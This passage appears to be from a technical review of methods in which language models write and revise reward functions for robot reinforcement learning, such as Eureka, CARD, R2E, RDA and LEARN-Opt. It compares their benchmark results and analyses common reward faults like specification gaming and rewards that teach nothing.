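One of the rewards printed in the paper, for the object-turning hand, makes this hard to accept. It has a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalised score of 1.45. Putting numbers into its rotation term shows that an object exactly on target earns either 1 or 1.65, depending on which of two equivalent ways the simulator stores the orientation. An object 180 degrees away from the target also earns 1. This looks more like a coding mistake than a principle, though training succeeded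 despite it.

### Pen spinning and starting from a human reward

Ma and colleagues' best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. They first had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. They then used the same reward to continue training the policy on a fixed sequence of poses, switching the target to the next pose as soon as the hand reached the current one. The final policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, which they describe as a first for a simulated hand of this kind.

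A policy with only the first stage of training couldn't complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the beginning with the same reward. The two-stage plan was therefore essential. People came up with both that plan and the list of poses.

The search can also start from a human reward, which replaces the first round's winner. Ma and colleagues tried this on several of the two-handed tasks, and on all of them it beat both the human reward and Eureka's usual search. In a task where the hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to success 11% of the time, and a single round of revision raised this to 91%.

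The human-written reward for the kettle task sensibly uses the distances from the fingertips to the two handles and from the spout to the bucket. But the spout distance, which is the term for pouring, counts only while each hand's five fingertip distances add up to less than 0.7. In training, the left hand's total averaged 0.88, so the pouring term was probably off most of the time.

Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The kettle example fits this idea, and so do the participants in Booth and colleagues' study who ranked the situations sensibly but still taught the agent to stand at the water. But Ma and colleagues didn't test this idea directly. The model had a summary of a failed training run and 16 attempts at a fix, and a person with the same help might have spotted the threshold too.

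### Testing a revision before training with it

Most of Eureka's computing time goes into training policies that the search then throws away. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with CARD, a method described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. CARD asks the language model for one reward per round instead of 16, and runs two rounds instead of five.

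CARD trains a policy with the first reward and stores some of the runs, each marked as a success or a failure. When the model writes a revision, CARD first applies it to the stored runs. The revision passes if every success earns more per step than every failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

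Here |τ| is the length of a run. In practice, Sun and colleagues accept a revision if a large enough share of the comparisons are correct. If a revision fails, CARD skips the training and tells the model which runs the reward ranked in the wrong order. Policies trained with CARD's rewards did about as well as or better than those trained with expert rewards on ten of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, including three on which they did clearly better.

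Sun and colleagues divide the total reward by the length of the run because successful runs usually end early, so a long failure can collect more reward in total. This makes the test easier to pass, but it also hides cases where a reward gives failure a higher total than success. Suppose the warehouse robot averages 0.4 per step in a run that reaches the mark after 20 steps, and 0.2 per step in a run where it fidgets beside the mark for 100 steps. The reward passes the test because 0.4 is more than 0.2. But the totals are 8 and 20, and the training algorithm maximizes the total, so it would teach the robot to fidget.

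The test also needs at least one success for comparison, which a poor first reward may not produce. Because the test treats all successes alike, it can't show whether a reward favours a gentle run over a rough one.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

Finding good reward weights by guessing them one round at a time is slow. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), or URDP, the language model selects the reward's terms and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next, favouring those whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. URDP alternates between selecting terms and setting weights, and uses estimates of uncertainty to help skip simulations that would add little.

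Mo's Chain of Uncertain Rewards does something similar after its check for unusual terms. It tunes each term separately against a measure of one aspect of the behaviour, such as speed or stability, and then adds the weighted terms together. Mo reports an average normalised score of 5.62 on the nine IsaacGym tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka, and a success rate of 65.6% on the two-handed tasks, compared with 55.3%. Bayesian optimisation reached a good result 35% faster than asking the language model for better numbers, and used 25% less computing. The check for unusual terms cut the number of training iterations by 20%. The paper doesn't name the language model that wrote the rewards.

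Tuning terms one at a time is risky, because the right weight for one depends on the others. If the measure for the warehouse robot's knock penalty is the number of knocks, a higher penalty will nearly always look better, since that measure doesn't include time. The final weights then have to restore the balance between avoiding knocks and saving time.

Mo's own tests also leave most of the gain over Eureka unexplained. Tuning the terms separately improved the IsaacGym score by 12.4% over tuning the whole function at once. Without separate tuning, the method would score about 5.0, still nearly twice Eureka's result. The check for unusual terms mainly saves time, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably accounts for much of the gain.

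### A measure of progress instead of a search

The authors of Eureka search because a reward written in free-form code can be wrong in ways that only training reveals. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, limit the damage that a wrong reward can do instead. In a single exchange, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks, writes code that works out the current subtask from the state, and writes a function Φ that measures overall progress. The agent then receives

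$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \text{bonus if the task is done}$$

The first two parts are potential-based shaping, so a poor progress function can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. The policy also gets a short description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object", as input.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates near 100% on two of the harder tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole. The methods they compared with, which included Text2Reward and the expert rewards but not Eureka, stayed below 15%. Training on four consumer graphics cards took about an hour per task on one benchmark and one to ten hours on the other.

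They also tried using the progress function directly as the reward. The agent's reward kept rising during training, but its success rate rose and then fell. Judging by the formulas, this may be because an agent that stops at 90% progress receives a reward of 0.9 on every step until the run ends. With shaping and a discount factor of 0.99, it would instead lose 0.009 on every step it waits.

Because of the same guarantee, the shaping can't express preferences about how the task is done. If the warehouse manager asks for the package to be delivered gently, "gently" would have to go into the bonus, but the bonus depends only on whether the task is done.

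### Remembering earlier winners

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses Eureka's loss of earlier rewards by keeping the five best from all rounds and showing the model some of them each time. After an open first round, it also divides each round's 16 requests among three prompts: one for unusual new terms, one for cautious repairs to the best reward so far, and one for a combination of two good rewards. The first prompt initially gets 12 of the requests, but by the fifth round it gets none and the other two get eight each.

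When Qwen3-Max wrote the rewards for every method, R2E reached an average normalised score of 2.49 on six IsaacGym tasks, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. Most of that gap comes from the cabinet task, where the human reward scores only 0.12, so R2E's perfect score of 1 becomes 8.1 after normalisation. Without the cabinet, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13, though R2E still leads on all five remaining tasks.

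Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates in each. Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run fast, AllegroHand is a robot hand that turns an object, and Pen is a two-handed task of opening a pen:

| Rounds × candidates | Policies trained | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
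| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

Chang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for revision than Ma and colleagues' test with 32 drafts. Five rounds of eight candidates did better on every task than three rounds of 16, with fewer policies to train. Beyond five rounds, extra candidates in each round seem to help at least as much as extra rounds. However, the differences on AllegroHand are small. Chang and colleagues also measured variation by retraining the winning reward five times, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the whole search.

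### Comparing the methods on equal terms

These papers don't all test the same version of Eureka. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a branching tree of rewards, reran Eureka with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini because GPT-4 was expensive and no longer commonly used. *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier rewards and runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, takes Eureka's budget to be 80 training runs, as do Chang and colleagues. Those 80 runs make up one search, whereas Ma and colleagues reported the best of five searches. In Chang and colleagues' version, Eureka scored 4.9 on the object-turning hand and the human reward scored 6.9, although Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka did at least as well as the human reward on that task.

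*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods in a shared program, with the same number of training runs for each. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks and second best on the fourth. None of the other methods, including Eureka, was consistently better than the rest.

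The researchers then switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most training reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback before the model sees it
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model its last four exchanges instead of only the latest

The last of these supports Chang and colleagues' criticism of Eureka's memory. Many of the cleverer additions, including several of the researchers' own, made no clear difference. A few simple changes to an existing method were enough to beat REvolve.

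They also found that later rounds bring smaller and smaller improvements. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first few rounds the model mainly adjusts the coefficients. Bayesian optimisation is designed for that kind of adjustment, which supports URDP's division of labour.

Rewards written by newer language models still seem to need revision. In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write rewards for agents that route data between 140 simulated satellites. Neither model's first reward was good enough. Each round of the search trained one policy for 0.2 seconds of simulated time. The search stopped once a policy delivered more data than one trained with an expert's reward, which happened by the third round. Further rounds again mostly changed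 coefficients and added little.

Casas and colleagues then trained new agents with the chosen rewards for a full second and tested them for 12 seconds. The search had ended because these rewards outperformed the expert's, but they did not in this test. Agents trained with the reward from Opus delivered about 3% less data than agents trained with the expert's, and those trained with the reward from GPT-5.4 delivered about 9% less. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so the rewards may be as good as the expert's.

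## Judging behaviour when no trusted score exists

Every search described so far has needed a score for choosing which policy to keep. For balancing a pole or routing satellite data, a suitable score already existed. For "push the package to the mark, gently", the obvious score measures only whether the package reaches the mark, so a search that relies on it can choose a policy that pushes the package too roughly.

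This has happened when a simulated humanoid had to move a box to a target, a task much like the warehouse example. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes the code for the benchmark's success check. The check measures only the horizontal distance from the box to the target and ends the run as soon as that distance is below 10 centimetres, so a box still in the air above the target passes. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on this task, the robot learned to throw the box.

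When no score measures how a robot performs a task, people can watch the robot and judge its behaviour. Alternatively, a language model can write its own measure from the task description, or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can assess recordings.

### People watching videos

Ma and colleagues tried using a person's comments for one task, teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The language model wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and the person's comment replaced the reward reflection.

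| Round | The person's comment | The model's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves in squat jumps | Rewards alternating legs and an upright torso, penalises jumping |
| 2 | It walks like a duck, with a low torso | Doubles the reward for an upright torso, rewards height, penalises a low torso |
| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalises uneven use of the legs and fast turning |
| 4 | The new code has lost the penalty for a low torso | Puts the penalty back |

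Anyone could have made the first three comments after watching a video. The person made the fourth after reading the code and noticing a missing line. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that they wouldn't require expertise, but someone who only watched videos wouldn't have noticed the problem until the robot crouched again.

The comments also left faults in the code that a video doesn't show. The term meant to reward alternating legs measures the gap between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot that holds the joints apart earns as much as one that strides. The legs did alternate in round 2, but by round 3 the robot was hopping on one foot, which this term doesn't discourage. The two joints may not be in the legs at all, because in a similar humanoid that Ma and colleagues describe, the first joints on the list are in the waist.

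To test the result, Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with the person's comments and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best reward for speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. This is good evidence that the speed score missed something people care about, but weaker evidence for the method, because all 20 students judged the result of a single conversation.

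*ICPL*, a later method, asks people for choices instead of comments. In *Hacking Reinforcement Learning with a Little Help from Humans (and LLMs)*, its developers call Ma and colleagues' experiment small and preliminary and describe their own as a much larger version. In one trial, described in a HackerNoon reprint, a volunteer watched six humanoid robots and picked the best and the worst without seeing their task scores. The robot picked as worst had the lowest score, 0.192. The one picked as best scored 4.520, but another scored 5.937.

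ICPL's developers call this a suboptimal choice, which assumes that the score is right. The volunteer may have misjudged which of two fast robots was faster, or may have preferred the way the slower one ran. A single choice doesn't show which. The search should follow the score if the volunteer misjudged the speed, but the volunteer's choice if it was a preference.

Most tests of such methods avoid this problem by using the task score to simulate a person's choices. *Scientists Use Human Preferences to Train AI Agents 30x Faster* explains that simulated choices have no noise and may miss real difficulties, such as people being unable to rank two videos or preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. ICPL's developers therefore also had people teach a humanoid to jump like a real human, a task with no clear reward function.

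Other systems build human feedback into the search. Text2Reward lets a user watch the trained robot and say what is wrong, which is how the user corrected the robot that misunderstood "lie down". REvolve, which did best in the equal-terms comparison of six methods, was designed to use human feedback to decide which reward functions to keep in its population.

The main problem with human judges is time, because somebody would have to watch every policy that a search trains. Ma and colleagues avoided this by sampling one reward per round, but they lost the protection against bad drafts that comes from sampling 16.

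### Measures that the language model writes

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) argue that Eureka automates the revision of rewards but still needs a person to supply the score that defines good performance. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts with a written description of the robot and a one-sentence goal, without the simulator's source code or a task score.

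1. The language model writes eight rewards, and the program trains a policy with each.
2. The program tests the policies and records their states and actions in tables.
3. The model works out what the goal requires, proposes a measure, and writes code that calculates it from the tables and ranks the policies.
4. The model repeats the third step until there are three separate ranking programs. Each votes for its favourite policy, and the majority wins.
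5. The model sees the winning reward and its measurements, and writes eight revisions.

The model writes three ranking programs once, after the first batch of policies, and the search uses them in every later round. Having three offers some protection against one badly chosen measure.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested this with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, on five simulated tasks. They ran ten searches per task and evaluated the final rewards with measures they had written themselves, which LEARN-Opt did not see. They also tried a version that used these human-written measures during the search. The table shows results from training runs with new random seeds:

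| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | Average with human measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Pole, squared angle error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0034 | 0.0056 | 0.0069 |

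The best of ten searches beat the benchmark's original reward on four of the five tasks. Eureka also did so on four, but it had the advantage of using the human-written measures during its search. For both systems, though, the average search was worse than the original reward on every task.

Cardenoso and Caarls therefore recommend running several searches and keeping the best result. However, they used the human-written measures to identify the best of the ten. A user without such measures would have ten rewards, most of them probably worse than a human-written one, and would still need a way to choose among them. LEARN-Opt's own votes might provide one, but the published results don't include a test of this.

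The last column of the table suggests that the self-written measures sometimes led to the wrong winner. On the ant, using the human-written measure instead raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation from 2.50 to 0.41. It also helped a lot on the quadcopter but made little difference on the humanoid and the cabinet. On the pole, the average was slightly worse.

In a separate test, Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote picked the same winner as the human-written measure across 150 sets of results. Agreement improved as the number of ranking programs rose to three, then levelled off. Asking each program for more measures reduced agreement. This may be because a program with several measures must weight them, the same problem that makes rewards hard to write.

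The tasks were also easy for this purpose. If the goal is to "run forward as fast as possible", the model hardly has to invent a measure, because speed is already in the goal. None of the five goals included a requirement about manner, such as "gently". For that, the model would have to choose between the number of knocks, the speed at first contact and the peak force, and the warehouse manager might care about only one of them. The ranking program would also be limited to quantities in the recorded tables, so it couldn't use force if the simulator didn't record it.

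### Turning a recording into a revised reward

Ma and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a vision-language model could watch the policy videos and write the comments in place of a person. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent, or RDA, does roughly this, with GPT-5 as both the designer and the judge. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, usually five to ten of them, and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks. Each round then has five steps:

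1. The program trains a policy with each reward and records three runs.
2. GPT-5 gets images from each run, together with the value of every reward term at those moments. It describes what the robot did and gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The program averages these scores and keeps the reward with the highest average.
4. GPT-5 can rewrite the one subtask that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour.
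5. It then revises the reward code to fix the fault it described.

Lee and colleagues ran five rounds, with four rewards per round for tabletop robot arms and eight for humanoids. A new policy could start from the previous winner's policy to save computing time.

In the package task, the instruction asked the robot to walk to the box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to the target. In one round, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed with its body. GPT-5 gave the subtask about hand placement 0.5, because the contact was weak and uneven. It rewrote the subtask to ask for both palms flat on the box throughout the push, and changed the reward for forward motion to

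$$r_{\text{forward}} = (1 - e^{-v}) \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here *v* is the speed of the box towards the target, counted as zero if the box moves away, and each *c* is a contact score between 0 and 1 for one hand. The formula uses the smaller contact score rather than the average, so if one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot loses nine-tenths of the reward for forward motion. GPT-5 applied the same condition to the reward for being close to the target.

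This revision turns the preference for using hands into a condition for earning the rewards that had made leaning worthwhile. A separate bonus for hand contact might not have been enough, because the robot could have given up the bonus and kept pushing with its torso. GPT-5 also increased the weight on hand contact and reduced the weight on forward speed.

The contact score measures how close each hand is to a single point at the centre of the box's rear face. A robot with its palms flat on the box, 30 centimetres either side of that point, scores about 0.22 for each hand. At 5 centimetres either side, it scores about 0.76. The reward therefore favours pushing with the hands close together, which nobody asked for, and a robot can get the reward without pressing on the box. GPT-5 also receives this score when it judges the next run, so it could mistake a wide grip for weak contact.

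### What the video analysis improved

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, giving both the same model, instructions and computing budget. To measure alignment, meaning how well the behaviour matched the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5 and rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. The success rate comes from the benchmark's own check.

| Tasks and reward | Alignment | Success |
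|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: human dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: human dense reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop tasks, reward statistics worked nearly as well as RDA, and the clearest difference was that only RDA solved the task of plugging in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, RDA scored much higher for alignment but succeeded slightly less often. This is consistent with a search that rejects shortcuts, since throwing a box onto the target may be easier than pushing it there.

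On the package task, RDA's robot reached full success within the first two rounds, but its alignment was only 0.30. A search that selected on success could not have distinguished between successful policies. RDA kept revising, and alignment rose to 0.68. Eureka's reward scored 0.28 for alignment and the human reward 0.08. The comparison with the human reward is not entirely fair. The benchmark had no written instructions for its humanoid tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and the benchmark's designers had never tried to reward this way of pushing.

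Lee and colleagues then added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the package and charger tasks:

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With the previous winner's policy as a starting point | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With analysis of recorded runs as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| With subtasks as well (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The analysis of recorded runs brought by far the largest gain in alignment, but these averages combine improvements in whether the robot succeeded with improvements in how it did the task. If both tasks count equally, and the package scores are those reported above, alignment on the charger task was about 0.34 for Eureka and about 1.00 for RDA. More than half of the total gain would then come from a task in which Eureka failed to insert the plug. GPT-4.1 was instructed to consider whether the robot reached the goal,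 so part of the gain in alignment is a gain in success. The package task is better evidence about how the robot did the task, because the robot was already succeeding at it.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because GPT-5 receives the value of every reward term at individual moments of a run, whereas Eureka's model receives only summary statistics. Giving GPT-5 those values without the images would show how much the images contribute.

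### How much the alignment scores can support

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings to reduce the risk that a model would rate its own work too highly. But both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. RDA keeps the policies that GPT-5 rates highly, while Eureka doesn't, so any bias that the two models share would raise RDA's ratings more than Eureka's. Having people rate a sample of the same videos would help check for this. Lee and colleagues report no such check, although they use the ratings as their main evidence of what people intended.

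GPT-4.1 rated five videos per policy four times each, for three training runs per task, for a total of 60 ratings per task. This reduced random variation within the ratings, but repeated ratings of the same video mostly measure how consistent GPT-4.1 is. The humanoid result is still based on four tasks with three runs each.

The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, but that would make the lowest possible score 0.2, and they report 0.08 for the human reward in the package task. They may have mapped 1 to 0 and 5 to 1 instead. Either way, RDA's final score of 0.68 in that task means an average rating between 3 ("partially correct") and 4 ("mostly correct"). RDA's robot followed the instruction much better than Eureka's, but its average rating from GPT-4.1 was still below the maximum of 5.

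The scores that guide RDA's search are coarser than the final ratings. In the package run that Lee and colleagues print, the seven subtasks received 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.64. Perfect hand placement would have raised the average only to 0.71. A candidate that fixed the hands but did a little worse on two other subtasks could lose to one that still leaned on the box. The average weights every subtask equally, whether or not the person does.

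GPT-5 can also describe a failure correctly and still miss its cause. In the same run, the robot stayed crouched against the box near the target until time ran out, without ever registering success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. One of the first rewards for the task, also printed in full, suggests another explanation. It gives a bonus of 8 for success, and success ends the run. If the box stands still 15 centimetres from the target, the terms that depend only on the box give about 0.23 per step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, these add up to almost 12 over a long wait, so the robot gets more reward by not finishing. The reward used in the recorded run had slightly different terms, so this may not be what happened there, but watching a video can't rule it out.

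In the charger example, GPT-5 did find a cause of this kind, which was that the reward levelled off near the socket and gave the robot little incentive to push the plug in. The same input can therefore lead to a useful diagnosis or a superficial one, and telling them apart requires RDA to train another round of policies.

That training takes a lot of computing time. A full search took 20 to 40 A100 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. Using fewer candidates saves time but gives worse results. On the package and charger tasks, going from eight candidates per round to two reduced alignment from 0.84 to 0.58 and success from 1.00 to 0.51.

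RDA also still uses a human-written success check. GPT-5 sees the code for the check, and its prompt asks for a large bonus when the robot passes. The experiments therefore show that a vision-language model can help judge the way a robot does a task when a person has already defined success, but not that it could take over defining success as well.

### Rejecting bad candidates, and judging without trials

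A vision-language model can also be used just to filter out unsafe candidates. According to Lee and colleagues, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of rewards for a car-racing game, adds such a filter to a Eureka-style search. Rejecting a car that drives dangerously is probably easier than ranking several acceptable driving styles, and the search can still use a numerical score to choose among the remaining cars. Lee and colleagues object that a filter only detects bad behaviour and doesn't show the designer how to change the reward. It also can't help if every candidate fails.

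All of these methods need a policy that someone has already trained and run. In a simulator, a bad policy only wastes computing time, but a hospital that wants a policy for choosing drug doses can't test 80 candidates on patients and compare the results. It has to rely on records of how past patients fared on the doses their doctors chose. If a candidate policy would often choose different doses, the records contain little evidence about what would happen, and there is no video for a person or a model to judge.

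## Finding faults in a written reward

A search can discard a bad reward without showing what was wrong with it. To repair the reward, a designer has to find the fault, and some faults are much easier to see than others. A crash is obvious at once. If the robot can't learn from the reward, the training curves stay flat, and if it can exploit the reward, the reward curve rises while the robot keeps failing at the task. But if the reward leaves out a safety limit, every curve can look normal until the robot breaks something.

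### Code that crashes or misreads the simulator

Crashes take the least computation to find because finding them requires no training. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) first run each new reward function on made-up inputs. If it fails, the language model gets the error message and up to three more tries. In one comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 together wrote 156 reward functions, all of which passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 80 that passed and 29 that failed. In 14 of those failures, the program couldn't find a function in the model's reply, and in 11 the code imported a library, which the prompt forbade.

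A function can also run without errors even though the model that wrote it misunderstood the simulator. In Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, each action is a number, with 0 turning the agent left and 2 moving it forward. Given only a brief description, Haiku sometimes got these numbers wrong, so its function rewarded the wrong action. The fix is better documentation. When the prompt explained every action and variable, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or made-up variables. That check doesn't show whether the function uses the numbers sensibly, and it would have missed the fault in Eureka's rotation code.

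### Rewards that teach nothing

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) call it *optimization collapse* when a reward gives no useful learning signal, so the total reward and the success rate both stay near zero throughout training. They found this in 21.2% of the rewards that Eureka generated for 20 simulated tasks with a pair of robot hands, and in 12.6% of those from URDP, the method that leaves the weights to an optimiser.

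In one of these tasks, the hands have to lift a pot, and the language model rewarded the pot's upward speed. Yang and colleagues say this speed fluctuates too much during contact to guide learning, so they removed the term. For other faults, the designer can increase a term that is too small to matter or reward an intermediate step when success is too rare.

A poor training curve doesn't always mean that the reward is bad. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with its benchmark's own reward. Its average return was 453 after 1,000 episodes (an episode is one run) and 882 after 1,600, so the lower figure reflected too little training rather than a faulty reward. Training with the rewards that Haiku wrote for the robot gave returns between 472 and 525. In one of the grid worlds, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. Every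 reward tried on this task, including one written by a person, led to success less than 1% of the time. Before changing a reward, it makes sense to train for longer and to try another reward on the same task.

### Rewards that rise while the task fails

Plotting the training reward and the task score together can reveal specification gaming. Yang and colleagues count a reward as gamed if the agent earns a lot of it while failing the task. They report that 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's were gamed. In their example, the hands have to open a pair of scissors, and the reward depends on how open the scissors are. The policy learned to hold them slightly open and collect some reward on every step.

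Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. They call this *reward flooding*, because the small rewards for each step outweigh the reward for finishing. The usual fix is to reward each milestone only once, or to use potential-based shaping.

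Together, Yang and colleagues' figures mean that nearly a third of Eureka's rewards, or about five in a batch of 16, had one of the two faults. Eureka filters out most of these by selecting rewards on task score, but someone who trains with a single draft has no others to choose from.

These failure rates need caution. Yang and colleagues measured them on rivals to their own method, although one rival, URDP, seems to be an earlier method from the same group. They give no failure rates for the new method and don't define exactly what counts as a reward that stays "near zero" or a high reward. The rates are averages over 20 tasks, so a user with a hard task may see far more failures.

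### Removing terms that don't affect the score

Yang and colleagues think both faults have the same cause, which is that language models choose terms that sound relevant without knowing whether they affect success. They try to measure this in advance and give the model the result:

1. They collect reward terms that Eureka and URDP used on 14 training tasks, and give matching terms a common name. The position of the pot and the position of the scissors both become "object position".
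2. They train policies with many different weights on these terms, and record each policy's task score and the value of every term at each step.
3. A model built for estimating cause and effect uses the weights and scores to draft a graph of which terms influence which others, and which influence the score.
4. A second program corrects the graph using the step-by-step records. It lets brief events, such as a ball hitting a hand, change the strength of a link for a moment without adding a permanent link.
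5. The language model gets the strong links as a list. It must give a weight of zero to any term that has no path to the score.

On six tasks outside the 14, policies trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average, about as often as URDP's. When the language model guessed the graph instead, the average fell to 9%, which is good evidence that the measurements matter.

The method avoids a search for each new task, but it still takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues trained 4,200 policies to build the graph, which took about 50 hours on eight A800 graphics processors. One round of Eureka's search took about an hour on the same machine, and Eureka needed four rounds after its first batch. The time saved therefore makes up for the preparation after about a dozen new tasks, not counting the searches that supplied the terms. For each task, the language model still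 writes 16 rewards, and someone has to train policies to find out which is best.

Removing a term can discard useful information. The task is to open the scissors, so a term for how open they are is relevant, but it rewards the same partial result repeatedly. Turning the term into potential-based shaping would keep the information and remove the exploit. The graph also can't show that the code for a relevant term has the wrong sign.

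A more serious problem is that the task score is the only thing that matters in the graph. A penalty for gripping a fragile object too hard may have no effect on the score. The rule in the prompt would then require the model to leave the penalty out.

Yang and colleagues also checked their rewards on recordings from a real robot. A person steered it through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, and the reward had to give each success a higher average per step than each failure. The rewards did so in 96.5% of the pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards that the model wrote without the graph, which is little better than chance. This kind of test needs no training and can catch a reward that favors failure. But it only covers the failures in the recordings, and a person who fumbles with the scissors may never think of holding them slightly open. Like CARD's test, it also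 misses cases where a long failure gets more total reward than a quick success.

### Telling the model what usually goes wrong

Wang and colleagues try to repair faulty rewards rather than prevent them. They used 13 simulated environments: nine grid worlds with sparse rewards, two reaching tasks for robot arms, and two tasks in which a robot runs or hops. After reading a sample of Haiku's rewards, they named three types of fault: reward flooding and misreading the simulator, which were common, and rewards too weak to guide the agent, which were rarer.

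In the grid worlds, their procedure works like this:

1. Haiku writes a reward, and the program trains a policy with it for 500 episodes.
2. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the program keeps the reward.
3. Otherwise, the program applies two rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, it warns of gaming. If the average reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it warns that the reward is too weak.
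4. Haiku gets its own code, the training figures, any warning and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a revision.
5. After at most three revisions, the program trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes.

In one example from the key-and-door task, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key with the door still shut. Standing still with the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door, and opening it ended the per-step reward. The policy succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku replaced the reward for holding the key with one for exploration, which raised success to 67% and then 78% in the short training runs. The final version also removed the exploration rewards and added a penalty for getting stuck, and success reached 99% after full training.

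To find out what made the difference, Wang and colleagues took away parts of the feedback. DoorKey is the task with the key and the door, and KeyCorridor is a similar task set along a corridor. The figures are average success rates over ten repetitions:

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2% | 12% |
| Haiku's first draft | 58% | 31% |
| Revised with training figures only | 69% | 12% |
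| Revised with figures and the list of common faults | 88% | 71% |
| Revised with figures, list and warnings | 98% | 87% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29% |

Refinement with the full diagnostics beat refinement with only the training figures by 29 points on DoorKey and 75 points on KeyCorridor. Most of the gain came from the list of common faults, which is the same for every reward. The warnings about the particular reward added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, and both differences could be chance.

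The KeyCorridor result is also unreliable. In five smaller reruns of the standard procedure, average success was between 35% and 71%. In another test, success fell from 71% to 18% when Wang and colleagues removed a third rule, which detects stalled learning. That rule can't apply to training runs this short, so the drop shows how much the results vary by chance.

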